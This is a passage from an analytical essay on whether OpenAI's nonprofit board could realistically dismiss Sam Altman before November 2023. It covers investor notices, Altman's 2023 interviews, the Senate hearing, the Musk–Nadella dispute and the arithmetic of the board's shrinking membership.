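The best evidence that investors discounted the warnings is the price of stakes in OpenAI. On 26 September 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $90 billion in a sale of existing shares. Buyers who pay such prices expect a return and don't think of the money as a donation. The business had also changed since the purple notice. OpenAI had no commercial products in 2019, but its tax return for 2020 describes offering selected developers access to its models through a programming interface. By 2023, investors could more easily believe that OpenAI would make a profit, and so treat the warning as outdated.

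However, investors could have believed every warning and still paid a high price. The break-even calculation shows that a small chance of an enormous return can be worth paying for. The price suggests that buyers thought OpenAI would probably succeed and that the board would let them share in the proceeds. It is little evidence of whether they had considered a sudden change of chief executive. Even buyers who took the notices seriously would have found nothing in them about that.

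There is little direct evidence of what investors thought before the dismissal. The clearest public statement came from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, at a conference in Paris on 10 November 2023, a week before the dismissal. The Economist reported that he asked the audience whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being", a dig at Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. Smith was presenting the nonprofit's control as a reason to trust a product that Microsoft also sold, not assessing the risk to Microsoft's investment, and an executive with private worries about the board would have been unlikely to raise them there. His remark shows that a major investor was happy to advertise the nonprofit's role, but not that Microsoft had planned for the board to use its power against Altman.

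Investors' surprise after 17 November is also weak evidence, because an investor can know he has no right to advance notice and still expect a phone call. Press coverage helps little with the earlier period, since the Wall Street Journal's headline that September was about the valuation and the share sale, not the terms attached to the shares. Even less is known about how employees understood what they had signed. OpenAI had described their stakes in the 2019 announcement as "startup-like equity". An engineer choosing between OpenAI and an ordinary startup might well have compared the likely value of the two offers and paid little attention to the purple box.

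## What did Altman say in 2023 about the board's power to fire him?

On 22 June 2023, almost five months before the board fired him, Altman said publicly that it could. He was speaking at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, where his interviewer had asked why anyone should trust him. Until then, readers had to infer the board's power from OpenAI's written accounts and its notices to investors. Interviewers and senators had been asking Altman related questions since the start of the year, mostly about money or about the power that AGI might give him.

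### From February to early June

Forbes published an interview with Altman on 3 February, shortly after Microsoft's new investment. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT*, reports his answers without the questions, but the topic was how OpenAI could reconcile its mission with making money. Altman said OpenAI had tried to design a structure "unlike any other corporate structure out there", and repeated that no single company should own AI and hoard its benefits. But he added, "If we really, truly get AGI and it breaks, we'll need something different." Bove takes this to mean a different company structure. If that is right, Altman was conceding that the existing structure, including the board's power over the chief executive, might fail when AGI arrived, which was the situation OpenAI had designed it for.

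Altman gave a longer account in March, the week OpenAI released GPT-4, on Lex Fridman's popular interview podcast. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* includes two exchanges relevant to who controlled OpenAI. In the first, Fridman asked how OpenAI had stopped being purely a nonprofit. Altman said the nonprofit was "still fully in charge" and had voting control, which let the company make unusual decisions, such as cancelling equity or merging with another organisation. As in his February blog post, he described the nonprofit's control as giving management freedom.

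The second exchange was about Altman himself. Fridman said that AGI might make him and a handful of others the most powerful humans on Earth, and asked whether he worried that power might corrupt him. "For sure," Altman said. He wanted decisions about the technology, and about who runs it, to become more democratic over time, and admitted that OpenAI hadn't worked out how. It would be "really bad" for any one person to be in control. When Fridman summed this up as distributing the power, Altman said he neither had nor wanted super-voting power or control of the board. (The transcript is garbled here, but the sense is clear enough.)

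Altman's March statement is close to his June one, but in March he said he had no power over the board, while in June he said the board had power over him. A board that the chief executive doesn't control may still be unable to remove him, for instance because its members are evenly split.

Fridman was not quite satisfied, and pointed out that AGI itself would carry a lot of power. Altman asked how Fridman thought OpenAI was doing, and did not go back to the structure. A little later Fridman said OpenAI should not open-source GPT-4, and his reason was that he knew the people there. Altman asked what knowing them had to do with it. It was a good question, since the point of being able to remove someone is that outsiders don't have to know whether he is a good person.

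At the Senate hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did not mention the board's duties or independence in this answer, though his written testimony covered both.

Three weeks later, Altman explained to an audience in Abu Dhabi why OpenAI would not sell shares to the public any time soon. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now* (Shin, 2023) relays Bloomberg's report of the event. Altman said that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, the company would probably make decisions that stock-market investors "would view very strangely", and he did not want them to sue him. He added that he held no equity because he wanted to be "non-conflicted".

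Altman had a good reason to avoid public shareholders, who might block a decision that served the mission but cost them money. Without them, though, only the nonprofit's board had clear authority within the group to stop a "very strange decision" if it was a bad one. Altman did not mention the board in the remarks that Shin quotes, and Shin understood him as wanting "to maintain control of OpenAI". About two weeks later, Altman told a different audience that the board could take that control away from him.

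### The exchange of 22 June

Altman's public standing was very high in the week of the Bloomberg summit. *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*, a Bloomberg News story in Government Technology, reports that he was among the AI experts who met President Biden in San Francisco. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, writes that Bloomberg had to rearrange the day's schedule because Altman was due at a White House dinner with the prime minister of India that evening.

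Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang interviewed Altman. She told him that he had an incredible amount of power and asked, "Why should we trust you?", according to an Analytics India Magazine article written after the dismissal. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a collection of seven quotations published the week of the event, includes his answer.

Altman said "you shouldn't" trust him, and that nobody should trust any one person with this technology. He said he did not have super-voting shares, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He said the technology's benefits, access to it and its governance belonged to humanity as a whole. If it really worked, he said, it would be quite powerful, and "you should not trust one company and certainly not one person".

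The remark about the board got little attention in that week's reports. Fast Company Middle East ran the headline "You should not trust Sam Altman" and placed his full answer last of the seven. Bloomberg's own news story left out the exchange about trust. Robison, writing for Fortune the same afternoon, focused on Altman's lack of equity. She reported that a nonprofit governed OpenAI and that Altman sat on its board, but not that the board could dismiss him. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman recalled the remark at Davos in January 2024 and noted that the board had since fired him.

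The equity question also came up on stage. Altman said he had enough money, but still got "a lot of selfish benefit" from the job: impact, a place in interesting conversations and an interesting life. He had wondered about taking "one share of equity" so that he would never have to answer the question again. Robison reported that Altman's only financial interest in the company was an "immaterial" fraction of an early investment through Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run.

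If Altman meant what he said, the threat of dismissal should have mattered to him. He would have lost most of the benefits he listed along with the job, whereas a founder who owns a tenth of his company keeps his shares when he is fired. Those benefits also meant that Altman was "non-conflicted" only about money. A chief executive who values influence has a motive to resist being fired, and to prefer directors who are unlikely to try it, whether or not he owns shares. In March, Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and the founder of Y Combinator, had given the New York Times two explanations for why Altman did a job that wouldn't make him richer. Graham said that Altman probably had enough money and that "he likes power".

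### A board for all of humanity

According to Analytics India Magazine, Altman also said in his June answer that he believed the board, "over time, needs to be democratised to include all of humanity". This sentence is not in the Fast Company report, but it fits his statement there that governance belongs to humanity, and his hope in March that decisions about who runs the technology would become more democratic.

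Altman had told the audience to trust neither one person nor one company. The board's power to fire him addressed only the first concern, because the board was at the top of OpenAI and its members chose one another. Altman hoped the board would later answer to the public, which would have addressed both concerns.

For the second check, making the board answerable to anyone else, the directors would have had to let outsiders vote on its membership or hand over some of the seats. Altman was one of the directors and could have proposed this. Neither report of the June exchange gives a date or a method for making the change, and three months earlier he had said that OpenAI did not have a method.

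How hard it is to fire a chief executive could also depend on what "democratised" meant. If the public elected the directors, a famous chief executive might campaign for candidates who liked him and become harder to remove. If OpenAI only consulted the public, through surveys or a non-voting assembly, the existing directors would keep their power to dismiss him. If governments appointed some directors, those directors might be more willing than OpenAI's friends to act against him, but they would bring their own political aims.

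In September he sounded more doubtful about private governance in general. Fortune (2023) reported on the 26th that he had told New York Magazine he had "so much sympathy" for the idea that something like OpenAI should be a government project. In a democracy, such a project would answer to voters through elected officials, which OpenAI's board did not. But he was expressing sympathy for the idea rather than proposing it, and a government that took over the project would replace the board's power over the chief executive with its own.

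### From a legal fact to a claim about safety

Altman's answer in June contains an argument, although he left its last step unspoken. It can be set out like this:

1. The technology is so powerful that nobody should have to trust one person with it.
2. Altman has no super-voting shares, so he cannot outvote the people who supervise him.
3. The board can fire him.
4. Therefore his power over the technology is under control.

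Altman did not explicitly assert the fourth step. On a cautious reading, he meant only that the board's power was one important protection among several that the world would need, which is hard to dispute. But he was replying to a question about trust, and a listener who heard that the board could fire him would naturally take it as reassurance. Two magazines later described his message in the stronger sense. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, wrote in Wired that he had portrayed the structure as a "firebreak" against irresponsible development, and TIME's *2023 CEO of the Year* (2023) lists it among the evidence he gave that OpenAI took its responsibility seriously. Both articles came out after the dismissal, when the board's power was in the news, so they may overstate how much he had emphasized it.

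The second step is true, but Altman conceded very little by it. He was right that he lacked a founder's usual defence against dismissal, but he had not given it up, because the OpenAI Nonprofit had no stock and so nobody could hold super-voting shares in it. Such shares matter in companies where shareholders elect the board. If a founder owns 15 percent of the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each, he has about 64 percent of the votes and can replace any director who opposes him.

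The third step was also true, at least under the 2016 bylaws, but the same is true of most companies. Unlike most directors, OpenAI's had a duty to the mission, which let them dismiss even a chief executive who was making investors rich. Altman could have made a stronger case on stage by mentioning that duty, which he had cited in his written testimony.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. A legal right to dismiss someone controls his conduct only if several other conditions hold, and Altman named none of them.

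To use this power, the directors have to know what Altman is doing. A board learns most of what it knows about a company through management, and outside directors have other jobs. Altman had described similar problems to Fridman in March, though he was not talking about the board. He complained that users' views were "totally meaningless" by the time they had been filtered up to him. When Fridman imagined a room in which a few people realise that they have made an enormous advance, Altman said that such moments already happened more often than people would think, and that there would be more such rooms. Information could lose even more of its meaning on the way to the directors above him, and he gave no guarantee in his June answer that any of them would be in the room.

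The directors also have to be willing to act on what they know. Dismissing a successful chief executive is disruptive and unpleasant, and the case for it is seldom clear. A director may be sure she would vote to remove a chief executive who was about to release a dangerous system, but she will find it harder to vote against one who takes slightly more risk every quarter or tells the board slightly less than he should. Altman did not say what kind of conduct would justify his removal, so he gave neither the public nor the directors a standard to apply.

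For the firing to last, the board needs practical power as well as the legal right. The directors must find an acceptable successor, and the chief executive's reputation can work against them. In the week he made the remark, Altman met one head of government and dined with another. A board that fires a chief executive with these connections has to explain its decision to people who know him much better than they know the directors.

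Firing a chief executive also comes too late to prevent the conduct that prompts it. If he overspends, his successor can cut the budget, but some decisions about very powerful AI might be impossible to reverse. Altman had told his Abu Dhabi audience that the chance of OpenAI having to make a "very strange decision" was "nontrivial". The board would need to hear of such a decision in advance and have the power to stop it. It had that power through the entity that managed the business, but in June Altman spoke only of the power to fire him.

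The reassurance weakens quickly when several conditions must all hold. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the directors learn of serious misconduct in time, an 80 percent chance that they then vote to dismiss the chief executive, and an 80 percent chance that the dismissal lasts. The chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody could have measured the real ones in 2023, but they show how the check can fail about half the time even when each condition looks fairly safe by itself.

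Altman's defenders could reply that the power to dismiss is useful mainly as a deterrent. A chief executive who knows that he may lose his job behaves better, so the board may never need to fire him. That is true of many chief executives and boards. But deterrence depends on the same conditions as dismissal, because the threat works only on a chief executive who believes that the directors would notice his misconduct, act on it and prevail. If he thinks any of these is unlikely, the threat is much weaker.

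The argument also assumes that the directors would judge well. A board that can fire a reckless chief executive could also fire a careful one and replace him with someone worse. When Altman told people not to trust one person, he was asking them to trust a few directors, most of whom they could not have named.

### A sincere account or a cheap reassurance?

There is a good case that Altman meant what he said. His statements were consistent. In February he said no single company should own AI, in March that he did not want control of the board, and in June that the board could fire him. He also volunteered points against himself, telling Fridman that power might corrupt him, that he was "pretty disconnected" from most people's lives, and that he had quirks that made him "not a great CEO for OpenAI". If he had wanted people to forget that he could lose his job, he would have had no reason to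 mention it to an audience of technology executives and reporters. Calling the board's power important also made it harder for him to complain later that using it was illegitimate.

Altman still risked little by saying this. The directors could fire him whether or not he mentioned it. In June that possibility was remote, and nobody in the audience could test whether the board would act. The larger promise, a board for all of humanity, had no deadline. Telling an audience not to trust him may also have made him seem more trustworthy, even if he did not intend it. He was then asking governments for rules on the most powerful AI systems, including a certification process and external audits, and it helped him to be seen as accepting limits on his own authority.

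Both readings could be true. A person can believe in a safeguard and also find it convenient to cite, and his words fit either description. This evidence can't establish his motives, but the public would have learned more from actions that required him to give something up than from the remark. He could have asked the board to publish its current bylaws, including the vote needed to remove him. He could have supported a rule that senior staff report safety concerns to the directors without going through him, or named the conduct he thought they should fire him for. He offered none of these in the interviews.

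## Did outsiders believe the board's power was real?

Outsiders who discussed OpenAI's structure before November 2023 argued mainly about money and Microsoft. Some said the nonprofit was in charge, some said profit or Microsoft had taken over, and some found the structure interesting but did not ask how it worked. Each view implied something about whether the board could dismiss Altman. Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly disagreed about who controlled OpenAI, but neither mentioned Altman's job in the remarks the press quoted. No senator asked about the board when Altman testified in May 2023. Believers and sceptics both treated the nonprofit as a sign of OpenAI's aims and paid less attention to its board's power to vote out the chief executive.

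### A sceptical note in 2019

Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine for people who work in charities, published a short, sarcastic note by Ruth McCambridge about the capped-profit partnership. She was commenting on a Financial Times report of 11 March 2019, the day OpenAI announced the partnership. She called the new entity "chimerical", wrote that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly", and asked what this meant for its mission. She put "only" in quotation marks when she reported that the first investors could earn no more than 100 times their money.

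McCambridge knew that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership, and that only some of the directors could have a financial interest in it. She mocked this arrangement as "partial inurement". Private inurement is the legal term for a charity's earnings flowing to insiders such as directors, which American tax law forbids. Her joke was that OpenAI applied to only some of its directors a standard that charities have to apply to all of them. Her legal criticism goes too far, because a director who holds a stake in a charity's business on fair terms is not necessarily taking the charity's earnings. But she had noticed that the people who were supposed to hold the business to its mission might profit from it.

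McCambridge also wrote that OpenAI would "cease being a nonprofit", which was wrong. The charity continued to exist, and she quoted OpenAI's statement that the charity governed the partnership. Her mistake is understandable, since OpenAI had just given its name to the business, but a reader who stopped after her first paragraph would have thought no charity was left to supervise the business.

At the end of the note, McCambridge listed the eight directors and separated the three employees, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman, from the five others. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, those five had enough votes to dismiss Altman even if all three employees opposed it. McCambridge didn't point this out. She was worried that money would corrupt a charity, so it mattered more to her subject which directors held stakes than how many votes it took to remove an officer. One note can't represent all the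 press coverage of 2019, but its readers worked in charities and presumably knew that a charity's board appoints its chief executive, so they were better placed than most people to see what the nonprofit's control meant for Altman.

### Musk, Nadella and Microsoft

By February 2023 the argument was about Microsoft, which had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI the month before. Musk, who had left the nonprofit's board in February 2018, complained that month that OpenAI had become something he had not intended. Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create*, covered the complaint for Fortune on 17 February. One caption in the article attributes to Musk the belief that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI, and another states without attribution that Microsoft was "effectively controlling the company".

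Musk repeated the charge in April, telling the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in an interview that Microsoft "has a very strong say, if not directly controls, OpenAI at this point". Nadella called the claim "factually not correct" in a reply that CNBC broadcast on 16 May. Both quotations are from Newsio's *Satya Nadella disputes Elon Musk’s claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI* (2023), which appears to be a copy of a CNBC story.

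GeekWire (2023), a Seattle technology news site, published a longer extract, in which Nadella said that OpenAI was "very grounded in their mission of being controlled by a nonprofit board", and that Microsoft had a "noncontrolling interest" and a commercial partnership. According to Business Insider, he added that Microsoft was, as far as he knew, the only for-profit company comfortable with leaving control to a nonprofit and its board. Gulf News' *Microsoft’s Nadella disputes Musk claim of controlling OpenAI* summarized his position as OpenAI's board "steering the ship". All these outlets were reporting the same interview, so they are evidence of one man's opinion and of how widely it was reported.

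Musk also made a more careful version of the claim. He worried that Microsoft was "more in control than the leadership team at OpenAI realises", and pointed to Microsoft's rights to the software and the models. *Musk Worried About Microsoft Control Of OpenAI*, an article in the Australian trade magazine B&T, quotes him. The article also quotes Nadella's answer, so it cannot be earlier than 16 May, but because it is undated it is weaker evidence of what people understood before the dismissal than the dated reports.

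Nadella and Musk were partly talking about different kinds of power. Nadella was describing formal power. In business law and accounting, a noncontrolling interest is a stake that does not let its owner direct the company, and Microsoft's stake fitted that description. Musk's "very strong say" was a claim about practical power, so they could both be right. But Musk overstated his case when he suggested that Microsoft might control OpenAI directly, since he cited no contract or vote that would allow it to. He had less excuse than most people for confusing the two kinds of power, because as a director until 2018 he had a vote on removing the nonprofit's officers.

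Neither man applied his view to Altman's job in the quoted remarks. The table shows what each answer to their question would have meant if the directors voted to dismiss Altman.

| Who had the last word at OpenAI | Who held this view in the exchange | What would follow from a vote to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Nadella | He leaves, and the board chooses his successor |
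| Microsoft | Musk | He leaves for good only if Microsoft accepts it |
| Altman himself | Neither | The board probably never holds the vote, or cannot make it last |

Musk and Nadella did not discuss the last possibility. They argued about whether an investor had taken control away from a charity, and they treated OpenAI's managers only as people whom somebody else might control. Shin's June article on Altman's refusal to go public came closer to raising that possibility, but it was about shareholders, not the nonprofit's directors.

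Asking whether the board could dismiss Altman if Microsoft wanted him to stay would have distinguished the three views. Nadella would have had to either say yes and publicly accept a risk to a very large investment, or say no and concede much of Musk's point. As it was, he could say that the board had control without saying how it might use it.

Both men also had their own reasons for the positions they took. Musk was an estranged co-founder who felt that OpenAI had abandoned the purpose he had supported. Nadella ran a company that wanted the benefits of the partnership without responsibility for the whole of OpenAI. B&T reported that the form of Microsoft's investment had allowed the company to avoid an antitrust review. If that is correct, Nadella also had a legal reason to deny control, because a company that controls another has in effect acquired it, and competition authorities review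 acquisitions. His statement accurately described the formal arrangement, but like Brad Smith's remark in Paris that November, it is poor evidence that anyone at Microsoft had thought about the board using its power.

### What the senators asked

CNBC broadcast Nadella's reply on 16 May 2023, the day Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and GeekWire reported both in one article. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the hearing, came out after the dismissal but records what people said that day. Thirteen senators asked questions over almost three hours, and none asked about OpenAI's board. The only boards any senator mentioned belonged to IBM, whose chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, also testified and helped lead its internal ethics board.

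Altman told the senators at the start that OpenAI was "an unusual company" and that a nonprofit governed it, giving them a chance to ask about the board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023) reported that he spent the first part of his speech on the corporate structure, the products and safety, but the structure took up only two sentences. The five provisions about the board and the profit caps were in his written testimony, which the senators also had.

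Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, said that the large technology companies' plan came down to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. "Missions drift," he said. He quoted OpenAI's original promise to work for humanity without needing to make a financial return, and said that seven years later the company was "largely beholden to Microsoft". His view is close to Musk's, but "beholden" is more accurate than Musk's wording because a company can be beholden to a partner that has no vote.

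Late in the hearing Marcus returned to the point. Even with a nonprofit like OpenAI, he said, "other people can buy those companies and do what they like with them". That was not true of the OpenAI Nonprofit, which had no shares to sell, but his example was stronger than his general claim. Microsoft had built OpenAI's technology into a chatbot known as Sydney, and left it on the market after it advised a New York Times journalist to get a divorce. Marcus would have withdrawn it. The decision was Microsoft's, because the nonprofit controlled OpenAI but not what a partner did with OpenAI's technology. This was again an argument about Microsoft, and when Marcus added that "maybe we have a stable set of actors now", he was thinking of what new owners might do, not of what the existing directors might do to Altman.

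Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey came nearest to the subject. He called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain "why nonprofit?", noting that OpenAI had even capped the returns of its venture capital investors. Altman answered that OpenAI's founders had not known how much computing power they would need, but had wanted to build the technology with humanity's interests at heart. Booker interrupted to say that this was all good and that he hoped more of it would get on the record, then asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising to give its investors a return. Altman wouldn't rule it out, but he preferred subscriptions. Booker then moved on to the small number of companies that dominated the industry, and mentioned that Microsoft backed OpenAI.

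Booker wanted to know why someone would build a company like this, and Altman's answer was about motive. A nonprofit that capped its investors' returns was good evidence that the founders wanted something other than money. To judge whether the structure was a safeguard, Booker would have needed to know who the directors were, how they learned what the company was doing and what they could do about it. The conversation turned to advertising as Altman was describing the founders' intentions, and it never reached the directors.

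No senator asked Altman who could fire him. His own position came up only in jokes and in a question about his pay. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether Altman would be qualified to run a new agency to regulate AI, he said, "I love my current job," and people laughed. Kennedy then asked about his pay.

Several people in the room vouched for Altman personally instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, had spoken to him in private and said that Altman cared "deeply and intensely". Booker said that he believed in Altman's values from their conversations. Even Marcus, who had asked why anyone should trust these companies, said that Altman's sincerity was obvious to someone sitting next to him. Booker still ended by saying that there were "noble companies" but that only rules would enforce safety. These speakers looked to government for a way to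 control a company like OpenAI.

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina wanted an agency that could grant licences and take them away, and Altman agreed. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri doubted that an agency would work, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" a regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise.

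Hawley's and Blumenthal's objections apply to a company's board at least as well as to a federal agency. Directors can come to share the outlook of the chief executive they supervise, especially if he sits on the board with them, and they depend on his staff for technical explanations. The senators therefore already had reasons to doubt that the nonprofit's board would control Altman, but they applied them to regulators that did not yet exist rather than to OpenAI's board.

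After the hearing, four senators sent Altman written questions. He answered ten of them in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), on matters such as legislation, copyright, children's mental health and legal liability. None concerned the nonprofit or its directors. Kennedy asked for the tests a model had to pass before OpenAI released it, and Altman replied that a "safety board" reviewed the most novel and capable models. This was a panel inside the company that carried out technical reviews or told employees to do so. Altman did not mention the nonprofit's directors when explaining how OpenAI decided whether a model was safe to release. His answers are dated 22 June 2023, the day he told the Bloomberg summit that the board could fire him.

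The senators had fair reasons for not looking further into the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. They had met to consider legislation, and a charity's bylaws and the state where it was incorporated govern the dismissal of its officers. Each senator had seven minutes for a first round of questions to three witnesses, and elections, jobs and fraud seemed more urgent in May 2023 than OpenAI's corporate structure. A senator who had read in the written testimony that most directors were independent might also have thought that the arrangement was sound. Still, Altman had offered the nonprofit's control as a reason for confidence in his company. With Altman under oath, the senators were in a better position than almost anyone else to find out how that control worked.

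### A former director on nonprofit boards

Holden Karnofsky, one of the five outside directors on McCambridge's list, published the most relevant general discussion of charity boards, *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, in June 2022, almost a year before the hearing. *Nonprofit governance*, a list of posts on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates the forum's copy to 28 June 2022. The essay defined a board as "the set of people who formally control a nonprofit" and described Karnofsky's experiences with boards as weird. He was then serving on four boards in addition to that of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He wrote that more than half of his opinions about boards came from dealing with those of organisations that Open Philanthropy funded.

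Karnofsky warned that any passage that seemed aimed at one organisation was about at least three, so his essay cannot count as a verdict on OpenAI. Its definition is still useful because he wrote that directors "formally" control a charity. Musk and Nadella did not make that qualification, and much of their disagreement depended on it.

*How to structure a non profit board*, an undated guide for new charities, attributes to him the view that a board's main function is narrow governance and acting as a check. It contrasts this with boards that help to set an organisation's vision and strategy. Directors who leave strategy to the chief executive can judge the chief executive's work more freely, because they have less of their own work to defend, but they also see less of it. Helping to make the plans would give them more information, but might make it harder for them to dismiss a chief executive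 for carrying out plans they had approved. A charity that wants its board to act as a check therefore has to give directors both enough distance to judge and enough information to judge correctly.

Commenters on a copy of *Nonprofit boards are weird* on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about advanced AI, raised several objections. One found it strange to call the board the only check on a chief executive, because large funders of small organisations also have enormous power. Another objection was that many organisations begin as one person's mission, so their boards can either keep that person or be left with a "zombie org" that soon dies. A third was that chief executives, not donors, appoint the directors. This does not quite fit OpenAI, where the directors elected one another, although Altman had a vote as one of them.

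The objection about founders would have been the hardest for a believer in the board's power to answer. Someone could accept that the directors had the legal right to fire the chief executive and still doubt how much of the organisation would remain afterwards. At OpenAI, that depended on how many of the staff would stay to work for someone other than Altman. However, the comments are undated, and some may have been written after November 2023, when this objection had become easy to think of, so they cannot be evidence that anyone had applied it to a nonprofit like OpenAI beforehand.

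### How far comment can stand for the public

The people quoted here had better access to the facts than an ordinary user of ChatGPT. Musk was a former director, Nadella was a business partner, Marcus was an expert witness, and Karnofsky had sat on the board. The senators could question Altman in person and had his written testimony. If they did not discuss the board's power over the chief executive, people with less information were probably not discussing it widely. This inference is weak, because employees, investors and lawyers may have talked about it in private, and a question can be familiar within a small profession without coming up in a broadcast interview or a Senate hearing.

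It is also hard to tell why the senators didn't ask about the board's power to dismiss Altman. They may have accepted that the board had it and seen nothing to ask, never thought about it, or decided that it had no bearing on federal law. The transcript fits all three explanations. Booker's exchange with Altman slightly favours the second, because he was plainly interested in OpenAI's structure and had the chance to ask about this power, but asked about something else. For most of the other senators, there is no evidence favouring any of the three.

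Press coverage also favours disputes between famous people. Musk's quarrel with Nadella was news because a billionaire had accused one of the world's largest companies of taking over a charity he had helped to found. A board's ordinary right to replace its chief executive is not news until the board uses it. Reports from spring 2023 therefore probably overstate how much Microsoft mattered to people's understanding of OpenAI, and they show very little about whether the public thought Altman could lose his job. Most people who used ChatGPT that year had no particular reason to consider that question.

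## Was the board itself visibly weak before November 2023?

The OpenAI Nonprofit's board shrank from nine directors at the end of 2022 to six by mid-July 2023, and it did not replace the three who left. All three departures were public four months before the board dismissed Altman. They made it harder for the board to dismiss him, so someone counting votes that autumn would have expected a deadlock.

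### Who sat on the board from 2019

When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI named a board of four: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Holden Karnofsky. Thirteen months later it had eight members. OpenAI did not announce every change after that. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, reconstructed them from tax returns, archived web pages and directors' LinkedIn profiles. His essay is useful for dates, but he published it the day after the dismissal, so his opinions have the benefit of hindsight.

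| Date | Change | Directors afterwards | Not OpenAI employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | OpenAI lists Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley and Zilis | 8 | 5 |
| 3 May 2021 | Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joins | 9 | 6 |
| 8 September 2021 | Helen Toner joins | 9 or 10 | 6 or 7 |
| Autumn 2021 | Karnofsky leaves | 9 | 6 |
| January or March 2023 | Hoffman leaves | 8 | 5 |
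| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | 7 | 4 |
| By 13 July 2023 | Hurd leaves | 6 | 3 |

The first row is doubtful. OpenAI named Shivon Zilis as a director in its announcement of 11 March 2019, but Loeber found that its new homepage, published the same day, listed Sue Yoon instead. OpenAI also listed Yoon, not Zilis, in its 2019 tax return, and according to Yoon's LinkedIn profile, she left that November. The evidence for Zilis is the announcement and the court filing that dates her membership from March 2019. Yoon seems more likely to have been the director for most of that year, because the tax return and her profile agree. The board had eight members either way, but for months an outsider could not have been sure who all of them were.

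Karnofsky's exit was quiet too. There was no press release, and his name disappeared from OpenAI's website between October and November 2021. He left because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor.

### The three departures of 2023

Hoffman announced in March 2023 that he was stepping down to avoid conflicts with his investments. His LinkedIn profile gives January, so the public may have learned of his exit two months late. Zilis left in March, on the 23rd according to Loeber. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (13 July 2023) credited the technology news site The Information with reporting her exit at the time. Hurd left after announcing in June that he was running for president, and the article described him as the third director to leave that year.

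These departures did not make the board look troubled. Hoffman had given a reason that many investors give. Hurd had an even better one, because he was running for office and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation forbids the charity to intervene in a political campaign. The ban does not cover a director's own candidacy, but by leaving he avoided any doubt. He dropped out of the race in October, and his board seat was still empty in November. Zilis gave no public reason.

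Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), published two days after the dismissal, cites unnamed people who said that Altman had asked Hoffman to leave and had been adamant about it. If they were right, the chief executive had pushed out one of the directors whose job was to supervise him. The public could not have known this in March, when Hoffman described his departure as voluntary. Other disagreements among directors and executives were also kept private.

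OpenAI's website may not have listed its directors that spring. Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, a repost of a press article written after the dismissal, reports that OpenAI first posted its directors' names in July 2023, after all three had left. Loeber found lists of directors on the site in 2019 and 2021, so July 2023 cannot have been the first time, but OpenAI may have taken the list down and later put it back. By late summer, the site listed six directors.

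### How many votes did a dismissal need?

Under the 2016 bylaws, the board could dismiss an officer by a majority vote of the directors present, as long as a majority of the directors in office attended. The next table assumes that this rule still applied in 2023, that every director attended, and that Altman and Brockman both voted against dismissal.

| Directors in office | Votes needed | Directors other than Altman and Brockman | How many of them could refuse |
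|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Between January and July, departures reduced the board from nine directors to six, which made it harder to dismiss a chief executive who sat on the board and had one reliable ally there. In January, dismissal needed five votes from the other seven directors, so two could refuse. In July it needed only four votes, but just four other directors remained, so all of them had to agree. If each of the others had an even chance of voting for dismissal, regardless of what the rest did, the motion would pass about 23 percent of the time on the board of nine and about 6 percent of the time on the board of six. These are not forecasts, because directors persuade one another, but they show how much the departures helped such a chief executive.

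The number of votes needed to dismiss Altman also depended on attendance, because only the votes of those present counted. If Altman and Brockman had stayed away from a meeting of the six directors, three of the remaining four could have dismissed him, so they were better off attending and voting no. If Sutskever had stayed away too, the three outside directors would have been one short of a quorum and could not have held a meeting. If the rule had required a majority of all directors in office, dismissal would always have taken four votes.

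Hurd's exit weakened the outside directors more than any other departure did. While he was on the board, the four directors who did not work for OpenAI could have dismissed Altman on their own if they all agreed. After he left, the remaining three also needed the vote of Brockman, Sutskever or Altman himself.

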